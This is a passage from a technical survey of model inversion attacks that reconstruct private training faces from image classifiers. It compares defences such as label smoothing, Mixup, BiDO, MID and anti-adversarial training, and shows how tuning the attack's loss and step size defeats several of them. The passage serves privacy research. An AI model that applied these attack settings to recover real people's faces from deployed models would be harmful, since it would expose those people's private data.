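The attacks took about 1.5 to 3.1 times as long. Fewer copies give most of the gain. Against a DenseNet-121, attack accuracy was 77.77% without averaging, 87.64% with 20 transformed copies and 88.44% with 100. For noisy copies, the amount of noise matters more than the number of copies. Very weak noise gave no improvement, and strong noise reduced the gain, probably because the target model had not learned to recognise noisy photographs.

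Averaging also helps against some defences. For a ResNet-152 trained with BiDO, which penalises dependence between images and internal signals, averaging over transformed copies raised attack accuracy from 35.11% to 62.58%. The ordinary attack achieved only 57.89% against an undefended network in the same tests. Much of BiDO's apparent protection therefore came from gradients that the ordinary attack couldn't use well.

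Both kinds of averaging raised alignment scores, but better alignment may not be the only reason for the gains. An attacker who averages over crops and rotations is searching for a face that scores highly in all of them. A real likeness is more likely to do this than an accidental pattern, regardless of how well the gradients align. The results for small images were mixed. With the KED-MI attack, averaging over transformed copies changed accuracy by less than one point in every test.

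### When confidence reaches its maximum

A gradient with a useful direction may still be too weak to follow. With cross-entropy, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits with respect to the image. The weight on the target person's logit is $-0.1$ when the model gives that person a probability of 0.9, but only $-0.001$ when the probability is 0.999. The other classes' weights are their probabilities, which also shrink. When the loss saturates in this way, its gradient falls to about a hundredth of its earlier size, even if the logits respond to the image as strongly as before.

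Changing the loss avoids much of this problem. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023), which introduced PLG-MI, uses a max-margin loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -o_c + \max_{j\neq c} o_j$$

The gradient of the max-margin loss has a weight of $-1$ for the target class and $1$ for its closest rival, however confident the model is. In attacks on a VGG16 trained on CelebA, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss quickly fell to zero. The gradient of Plug-and-Play's hyperbolic loss lasted longer, and that of the max-margin loss was the steadiest. The target's logit kept rising with the max-margin loss but levelled off with the other two.

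Saturation is a problem only when the target model assigns very high confidence to a face that is still a poor likeness of the right person. How often this happens depends partly on how the model was trained.

### Smoothing the training labels

An ordinary training label gives the correct class a value of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing replaces this label $t$ with

$$t^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,t + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

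for every class. With three classes and $\alpha = 0.3$, the label $(1,0,0)$ becomes $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$. Developers use this to make models less overconfident and often more accurate. With $\alpha = -0.3$, the label becomes $(1.2, -0.1, -0.1)$, so training penalises any probability on the wrong classes more heavily.

Positive and negative values of $\alpha$ have opposite effects on the logits. With 530 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the training loss is lowest when the correct logit is about 8.5 above the others, and a larger gap increases the loss. With $\alpha = -0.05$, the correct class has a label of about 1.05. The training gradient on its logit is $y_c - 1.05$, which can't reach zero because the predicted probability $y_c$ can't exceed 1. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits apart even after $y_c$ is close to 1.

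Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, show the consequences with points on a plane. They trained small networks to separate three classes, then moved a point from one class until each network was 95% confident it belonged to another. With ordinary labels, the point took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest training point of the target class. With positive label smoothing, it took 3,113 steps but ended only 0.65 units away, because the network was highly confident only near its training data. With negative smoothing, the network was confident almost everywhere, so the search stopped after 53 steps, just across the decision boundary.

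They then ran Plug-and-Play against ResNet-152 face classifiers. For the last column of the table, they trained a new network on the reconstructions alone, instead of using the standard evaluator, and measured how many of the real training photographs it could identify.

| Private data and labels | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy | Photographs identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ordinary | 94.9% | 94.3% | 61.2% |
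| FaceScrub, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 97.4% | 95.2% | 71.0% |
| FaceScrub, $\alpha = -0.05$ | 91.5% | 14.3% | 16.5% |
| CelebA, ordinary | 87.1% | 81.8% | 59.8% |
| CelebA, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 95.1% | 92.9% | 66.1% |
| CelebA, $\alpha = -0.05$ | 83.6% | 26.4% | 7.1% |

Positive smoothing increased leakage by every measure, most of all when there were few photographs of each person. Some of the increase may come from better recognition, since the CelebA model became eight points more accurate. Lower model accuracy explains much less of the protection from negative smoothing. On FaceScrub, negative smoothing lowered model accuracy by 3.4 points and attack accuracy by 80 points. In the same tests, a network trained with the MID defence was slightly less accurate than the negatively smoothed one, at 91.1%, but the attack still reached 92.0% against it.

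Struppek and colleagues tested the attack's stages separately to find out where it failed. The attack selected worse starting faces from a common pool of 10,000 when it used the model trained with negative smoothing. Negative smoothing harmed the search most. The gradient pointed in a similar direction from one step to the next with ordinary or positively smoothed labels, but with negative smoothing it often turned by a right angle or even reversed, so later steps undid earlier ones. The final selection made little difference.

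*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks* complicates this account with plots of the gradients for a network with negative smoothing. The plots clearly trace eyes, a nose and a mouth, although the standard attack reached only 10.5% accuracy. The two findings are compatible, because a plot of where a gradient is strong doesn't show whether its direction is steady. A gradient can be strongest around the eyes at every step and still alternate between making them wider and narrower. The plots suggest that the network still responds to facial features but the attack failed to use them.

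### Certainty about strangers' faces

The generator's first faces show people the target model has never seen. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues asked how confident defended models are about such strangers, and whether that confidence misleads the attack. They measured confidence by averaging each network's highest class probability over photographs of CelebA people who were not in the training data. The table shows their results for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub. The defence MIDRE erases random patches of the training photographs, and BiDO+ is a version of BiDO that also trains on strangers' faces to reduce overconfidence.

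| Training method | Model accuracy | Confidence about strangers | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4% | 0.42 | 85.9% |
| BiDO | 92.5% | 0.60 | 49.4% |
| MIDRE | 90.6% | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.2% | 0.90 | 16.0% |
| TL-DMI | 91.7% | 0.48 | 25.9% |
| BiDO+ | 93.2% | 0.22 | 52.4% |

BiDO, MIDRE and negative smoothing all made the network more confident about strangers. Zhang and colleagues trained eight versions of the network with each defence, varying the defence's strength, and the versions had similar model accuracy. For each defence, attacks were less accurate against the versions that were more confident about strangers, with correlations between $-0.91$ and $-0.96$.

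They think the attack reaches high confidence too soon. They mapped the target model's confidence over a two-dimensional slice of the generator's codes. In the ordinary network, only a small region around the target person scored highly, so rising confidence led the search towards that person. In the defended networks, high scores covered broad regions that included other people's faces. The search entered one of these regions early, its gradient faded, and it stopped at a face that had near-maximum confidence but was still far from the target person.

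This kind of protection makes the model less useful for recognising people in public places, where most passers-by are strangers. At a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of photographs of known people, the ordinary network would also accept 19% of strangers, and the network with negative smoothing would accept 98%.

Overconfidence can't fully explain the protection. TL-DMI protects strongly but raises confidence about strangers only slightly. BiDO+ is much less confident about strangers than BiDO, but the attack does only three points better against it. Most of BiDO's protection in this test must therefore have another cause, such as the imperceptible features that Torp and colleagues propose.

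### Changing the confidence without retraining

Correlation between confidence and protection doesn't show that one causes the other, since a stronger defence may change both. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the confidence of finished networks by dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$y_c = \frac{e^{o_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{o_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 softens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. With logits of 5, 2 and 1, the top class has a probability of 0.94 at $T=1$ and 0.54 at $T=4$. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted labels and the model's accuracy don't change.

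Raising one defended network's temperature from 4 to 35 lowered its average confidence about strangers from 0.90 to 0.37, and attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. Sharpening an undefended network raised its confidence about strangers from 0.38 to 0.94, and attack accuracy fell from 90% to 56%.

The temperature neither adds nor removes information about anyone's face, and a white-box attacker can see the logits and divide them by any number. These differences in attack accuracy therefore come from the way the attack uses the outputs, not from what the networks contain, and they show how much that choice can affect a result.

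How the temperature affected the attack is less clear. Plug-and-Play's usual loss depends on the logits only after dividing them by the sum of their absolute values, and there the temperature cancels:

$$\frac{o/T}{\|o/T\|_1} = \frac{o}{\|o\|_1}$$

If Zhang and colleagues used this loss, as they specify for their experiments in general, the temperature did not affect the gradients. It could have affected only which codes the attacker selected at the start and which images at the end, because those selections are based on probabilities.

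Selection seems to have too small an effect to explain the results of the temperature experiment. When Struppek and colleagues originally tested Plug-and-Play on an undefended network, removing the first selection step lowered the attack's score by less than four points and removing the last lowered it by about 13. Sharpening the outputs in the temperature experiment lowered it by 34. Either the selection steps matter far more for the networks in that experiment, or the attack's loss there used probabilities directly. Only the second possibility would support the idea that softening the outputs restored a faded gradient. Repeating the experiment with a fixed set of starting codes and no final selection would settle the question.

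### Blended photographs

Zhang and colleagues also found strong resistance without overconfidence in networks trained with Mixup, a common technique that blends pairs of photographs and their labels:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde t = \lambda t_i + (1-\lambda)t_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If 70% of a blend comes from Alice's photograph and 30% from Bob's, the network learns to assign a probability of 70% to Alice and 30% to Bob.

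For the ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, Mixup lowered the Plug-and-Play attack's accuracy from 85.93% to 10.93%, while the model's own accuracy fell from 96.39% to 94.64%. The model's average confidence about strangers fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Softer labels alone don't explain the protection, because positive label smoothing left attack accuracy at 86.27%. Zhang and colleagues observed that the attack had smaller gradients and ended further from the intended person. They suggest that blending the photographs changes the signals that distinguish one identity from another.

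The attack accuracy of 10.93% is at best a lower limit on what an attacker could recover from the network, so it doesn't show that the network had lost those signals. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks* later raised attack accuracy against another Mixup network from 48.8% to 90.6% by changing only the loss and the step size. This stronger attack may do less well against Zhang and colleagues' network, because they most often mixed two photographs in similar amounts, whereas the other network trained with milder blending, in which one photograph usually dominates.

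## Does robustness to small input changes predict leakage?

A face classifier's robust accuracy is its accuracy on photographs that someone has altered, by an amount too small to see, to make the classifier fail. Two classifiers that recognise new, unaltered photographs equally well can differ greatly in robust accuracy. Among recent face classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy tend to leak more. The usual explanation is that they rely more on features people can see, such as the shape of a nose, and that an attacker can reconstruct those features.

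### Robust and non-robust features

In an adversarial example $x+\delta$, a small change $\delta$ to a photograph $x$ makes the classifier get it wrong, and a limit $\epsilon$ on how far any pixel value may move keeps the change hard to see. Adversarial training defends against this by training on the most harmful changes within the limit:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

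Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ for the training loss. At every step, the developer searches for the change to the photograph that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered photograph correctly. This changes what the network learns, whereas the noisy copies that Jin and colleagues use add robustness only when the service answers a query.

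Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on new data but that people can't see and small changes easily destroy. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes their main experiment. They altered each image slightly until a network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still did well on ordinary ones, so the imperceptible changes must have contained patterns that also predict the label in ordinary images.

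A simple example shows why this matters for inversion. Suppose a classifier tells Alice from Bob by the score $n + 100t$, where $n$ measures the shape of the nose and $t$ measures a faint skin texture. In Alice's photographs $n$ is 1 and $t$ is 0.01, so each feature contributes 1 to her score of 2. In Bob's photographs the values are $-1$ and $-0.01$. Changing $n$ by 0.03 can lower Alice's score by only 0.03, but changing $t$ by the same amount can lower it by 3, which is enough for the classifier to label her as Bob. An attacker who follows the gradient to reconstruct Alice will also change the texture 100 times as fast as the nose, and may reach a high score with the wrong nose. Adversarial training against changes of this size would make the texture useless to the classifier, so it would have to rely on the nose, and so would the attacker.

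Not everyone accepts this division. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful, since if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a network that relies on them may still hold visible information. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* adds that some adversarial examples use no features of the data and only exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Low robust accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network relies on non-robust features.

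### Reconstructing a bird

Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) ran the first direct test in *Robust or Private?*. They trained three classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. One was a ResNet trained adversarially, with image changes of up to 10 of the 255 brightness levels. The others were a ResNet and a VGG16 with ordinary training.

The simplest attack started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels to raise the logit for one class. The ordinary ResNet classified the image as a bird after 3 steps, but the result was full of repeated patterns. The adversarially trained ResNet took 1,136 steps to do so, and the images made with it usually showed a single recognisable animal or vehicle.

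The ordinary network also responded to visible features. When Mejia and colleagues gave it the bird image reconstructed from the robust network, its bird logit was 21, compared with an average of 11 on training photographs. The attack on the ordinary network had reached 150 with a meaningless image, so a search for the highest logit would not stop at a recognisable bird. A second attack, which started with a coarse image and gradually added detail, produced clearer pictures from the ordinary networks but hardly changed those from the robust one. Both results suggest that the simple attack missed information in the ordinary networks.

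Reconstructions from the robust network lacked some details of the training photographs. Ships were reconstructed with water and aeroplanes with blue sky, because most training photographs of those classes share these backgrounds. Dogs appear in many settings, and their reconstructions had only patches of contrasting colour behind them. Logos on aeroplanes and advertisements on trucks were too blurred to recognise.

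Mejia and colleagues tried to measure success by the pixel distance from each reconstruction to the nearest training photograph. The average was 82.4 for the robust ResNet, 97.1 for the ordinary one and 132.5 for the VGG16. They used each target model's own features to choose the nearest photograph, so the three averages are not strictly comparable. They also acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish recovering a particular photograph from recovering a class's general appearance. The pictures of typical birds and ships look much more like the latter.

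Adversarial training can also affect membership inference, a separate risk. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that six robust training methods all made it easier to tell which examples were in the training set. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) proved that, for a simple kind of data, the risk can rise or fall depending on the size of the input changes and of the training set. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) likewise found that greater robustness doesn't necessarily reduce privacy. As with overfitting, a change in membership inference risk is weak evidence about class reconstruction.

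### Predicting leakage from robust accuracy

Torp and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of face classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. A photograph counts as correct only if the classifier withstands all four. At the usual limit of 0.031, about 8 of 255 brightness levels, robust accuracy was zero or nearly zero for every network, so they used much smaller limits. Even the largest, 0.0025, is less than one brightness level, so saving the altered photograph as an ordinary image file could erase the change. The tests therefore measure how sensitive a network is more than how easily someone could fool it in practice.

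The table shows results for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, attacked with Plug-and-Play.

| Network | Model accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.0025 | Limit 0.0005 | Limit 0.00001 | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.8% | 12.2% | 89.9% | 96.0% | 88.2% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 12.1% | 84.7% | 92.3% | 78.0% |
| MID | 95.0% | 0.6% | 77.0% | 92.8% | 39.1% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% | 19.0% |

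Robust accuracy can slightly exceed model accuracy here because the two come from different sets of photographs.

Torp and colleagues then fitted a regression to 18 networks, which covered these three defences and undefended models on two face datasets and two sizes of ResNet. It predicts the attack accuracy $\mu$ from the model accuracy $A$ and the three robust accuracies $R$:

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=\beta_0+\beta_1A+\beta_2R_{0.0025}+\beta_3R_{0.0005}+\beta_4R_{0.00001}$$

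The fit was very close, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.952 and an average error of 4.2 percentage points. Leaving out model accuracy did not lower the pseudo-$R^2$, while model accuracy alone gave only 0.485. They conclude that robust accuracy predicts leakage almost perfectly and that ordinary accuracy adds little.

The second conclusion is weaker than it looks. With a limit of 0.00001, robust accuracy is close to ordinary accuracy, and within five points of it for 15 of the 18 networks. The regression without $A$ therefore still contains most of the information in $A$. The equation also has five coefficients for 18 networks, which makes a close fit easier. With the IF-GMI attack, the pseudo-$R^2$ was 0.837.

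Robust accuracy at any one limit is not enough to rank the networks correctly by leakage. On CelebA, a ResNet-18 with the MID defence had twice the robust accuracy of the undefended one at a limit of 0.0025 (16.8% versus 8.4%), but the attack did worse against it (38.6% versus 63.4%). The regression fits because it combines robust accuracy at all three limits.

Torp and colleagues did not expect the relationship to hold for defences that disrupt the attacker's gradients. The ResNet-152 trained with negative label smoothing was about as robust as the one trained with MID at a limit of 0.0005, but the attack's accuracy against it was only 16.0%. Either such defences remove information without making the network more fragile, or the information is still there and the attack failed to find it.

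### Training a network to be fragile

To test whether reliance on non-robust features causes the protection, Torp and colleagues designed a training method that encourages it. Anti-adversarial training adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\min_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta,x+\delta,y')\Big]$$

For each photograph, the developer picks a wrong person $y'$ at random. If the photograph shows Alice and the wrong person is Bob, the developer finds a tiny change that shifts the network's output towards Bob. The network is then trained to label the original "Alice" and the altered copy "Bob". The two pictures look identical to people, so the network has to rely on patterns that people can't see to tell them apart. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training encourages this.

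Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, five of them chosen at random to have the extra term. Plug-and-Play reached 84% against the ordinary networks and 6.5% against those with the term. The average feature distance to the nearest real photograph rose from 0.79 to 1.22.

Training this way also made the network extremely sensitive to small input changes. In their main comparison, it was 93.9% accurate on ordinary photographs, but only 11.9% accurate when each pixel value could change by up to 0.00001. Training was also unstable, and accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly in the later stages, so they saved the network at points where its accuracy was acceptable. Weaker versions of the extra term still protected well. With a quarter of the usual weight, attack accuracy was 9.9%, and robust accuracy at the same limit was 30.7%.

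The experiment assigned the extra term to networks at random, so it shows that the term caused the drop in attack accuracy. It doesn't show that the networks had lost the visible information. Training a network to change its answer after a tiny input change gives an attacker many ways to raise the score without improving the likeness, as with the skin texture in the simple model. The attacker's search may then fail even if the network still responds to the shape of the nose.

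A stronger attack recovered much more in some cases. Against a DenseNet-169 trained on CelebA with the extra term, Plug-and-Play reached 8.6% and IF-GMI reached 38.9%. The clearest exception is a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA, which shows that fragility to small input changes is not enough to protect a model. Its robust accuracy was zero at a limit of 0.0005, but IF-GMI still reached 78.3%, compared with 91.3% for an undefended network.

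The method also helped on images other than faces, though less. On a ResNet-152 that recognises dog breeds, it lowered attack accuracy from 82.0% to 38.6% and model accuracy from 86.7% to 81.4%. With MID, model accuracy was similar, at 82.0%, but attack accuracy was about ten points higher, at 48.4%.

### Changing the attack

Shailen Smith, Torp and Adam Breuer later re-examined the apparent exceptions in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They attacked 13 kinds of target model, each trained with two architectures (ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169) on each of two face datasets, for a total of 52 networks. Nine kinds used a defence or anti-adversarial training. The other four were an undefended model, one trained with Mixup, and two with adversarial training of different strengths.

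The experiments kept the networks and the generator fixed and changed only the loss and the step size of the Plug-and-Play attack. The table shows attack accuracy for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. The last column gives the best result among the original attack and two changed versions. Trap-MID is a defence that plants hidden trigger patterns in a network, so that an attack finds the triggers instead of the face.

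| Network | Original attack | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| No skips in the last stage | 47.4% | 63.1% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Mixup | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 67.6% | 84.2% |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 43.0% | 63.2% |
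| Anti-adversarial training | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The improved attack gained most against defences that had seemed among the strongest. Negative label smoothing appeared to reduce leakage to an eighth of the undefended level, but most of that protection disappeared when the attacker used different settings. When Struppek and colleagues introduced this defence, they tested it against both kinds of change separately, but not together. A network defended with Trap-MID leaked more under the improved attack than an undefended network does under the original one.

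The gains vary with the data and the attack. On CelebA, attack accuracy against the ResNet-152 with negative label smoothing rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. When Smith and colleagues made the same changes to IF-GMI, the original version remained the best for 10 of the 13 FaceScrub networks. Negative label smoothing was again the main exception, where accuracy rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. An attacker therefore has to find settings that suit both the defence and the attack, and a defence that withstands a few settings may fail against others. Anti-adversarial training may also fail against other settings, although neither change helped against it on FaceScrub. A natural next step would be to try averaging gradients over altered copies, which worked well against BiDO.

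### Two evaluators, two rankings

The standard evaluator of reconstructed images is an ordinary Inception-v3 network, which may accept a reconstruction because of non-robust features that it shares with the target model. Smith and colleagues also scored the same reconstructions with a second Inception-v3, which they trained adversarially. On real FaceScrub photographs, the ordinary evaluator was 96.9% accurate and the robust one 93.3%.

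The table compares three ResNet-152 networks under the original Plug-and-Play attack. The last column gives the FaceNet feature distance, which is lower for closer likenesses.

| Network | Model accuracy | Standard evaluator | Robust evaluator | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 92.8% | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 89.1% | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

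Adversarial training appears to halve leakage when measured with the standard evaluator, but to double it when measured with the robust one. Smith and colleagues do not treat either evaluator as correct, but they conclude that standard scores understate leakage from models that rely on visible features.

That conclusion is plausible, since attacking a robust network should produce more visible features and fewer hidden ones. But the robust evaluator may have the opposite bias. It shares a training method with the robust networks, just as the standard evaluator shares one with the undefended network, and Ho and colleagues found that images optimised against one network often fool another trained on the same task. The 90.1% score could therefore be inflated in the same way as the 82.3% score.

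The ranking of the three networks by FaceNet distance depends on the attack, so it doesn't show whether robustness predicts leakage. With the original attack, the more weakly trained robust network gave the reconstructions closest to real photographs, and the more strongly trained one gave the furthest. With the best attack on each network, the undefended network's reconstructions were the closest, at 0.712, compared with 0.758 and 0.829 for the robust ones. By the robust evaluator's measure, the undefended network was still the safest of the three.

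The evaluators agree about some models, such as the network with anti-adversarial training, which scored 5.8% with one and 4.2% with the other under the original attack. The size of the disagreement also depends on the data. On CelebA, switching from the standard evaluator to the robust one raised the undefended ResNet-152's score slightly, from 45.9% to 51.8%, but raised the more strongly trained robust network's score from 26.6% to 73.4%. Determining which reconstructions are recognisable requires human judgement, or a measure checked against it.

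### Predicting leakage for other defences

The original regression did not generalise well. When Smith and colleagues applied its published coefficients to 32 networks with other defences or training methods, the pseudo-$R^2$ fell from 0.952 to 0.317.

They then fitted the same equation to 16 of their own networks, all either undefended or trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, and tested it on the same 32 others. The table shows the results for each way of measuring leakage. The typical error is the root mean square difference between predicted and measured attack accuracy.

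| Attack | Evaluator | Pseudo-$R^2$ on the other 32 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 0.598 | 28 points |
| Best of three | Standard | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Original | Robust | 0.701 | 16 points |
| Best of three | Robust | 0.740 | 16 points |

Fitting the equation to new networks raised the pseudo-$R^2$ from 0.317 to 0.598 before any change to the attack or the evaluator. The coefficients evidently depend a good deal on the networks used to fit them.

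The pseudo-$R^2$ in the first row is also misleading. The 32 attack accuracies had a standard deviation of only about 19 points, so predicting their average for every network would have given a smaller error than the equation's 28 points. The equation partly captured which networks leaked more, but its predictions were far from the measured values. In the last row, the standard deviation was about 26 points and the error was 16, so robustness was a useful predictor there.

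Better attacks account for some of this improvement. For the FaceScrub ResNet-152 trained with negative label smoothing, the original attack reached 10.5% accuracy, whereas the first equation predicts about 60% from the network's robustness. The best attack reached 69.2%, which is much closer to the 81% or so predicted by the equation fitted to the best attacks.

The change of evaluator is harder to interpret because the robust evaluator may favour images from robust networks, which would account for part of the improved fit. Eight of the 32 networks had adversarial training, and their robust accuracy at a limit of 0.0025 was 63% to 89%. The equation was fitted to networks whose robust accuracy was at most 29%, so its predictions for these eight are extrapolations. For the more strongly trained ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, it predicts that about 96% of reconstructions succeed. The standard evaluator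 accepted 43.0% and the robust one 90.1%.

Robust accuracy was still a much better predictor than the alignment score, which had a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.085 on the same 32 networks. Robust accuracy is also more practical because a developer can measure it without running an inversion attack or knowing which generator an attacker would use.

Apart from the experiments with anti-adversarial training, the evidence is a correlation across networks that differ in many ways besides robustness. The regressions cover only faces, and both attacks used a generator trained on the same public photographs. Smith and colleagues reused many of the networks that Torp and colleagues had trained, so the second study is not an independent replication.

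Results for Trap-MID show that robust accuracy can't fully explain leakage. On FaceScrub, the ResNet-152 networks with Trap-MID and TL-DMI had almost the same robust accuracy, which was zero at the two larger perturbation limits and about 85% at the smallest. Yet the best attack reached 87.3% against Trap-MID and 45.9% against TL-DMI, and leakage measured with the robust evaluator was also about twice as high for Trap-MID. This is probably because Trap-MID's planted triggers make a network easy to fool without reducing its reliance on visible features.
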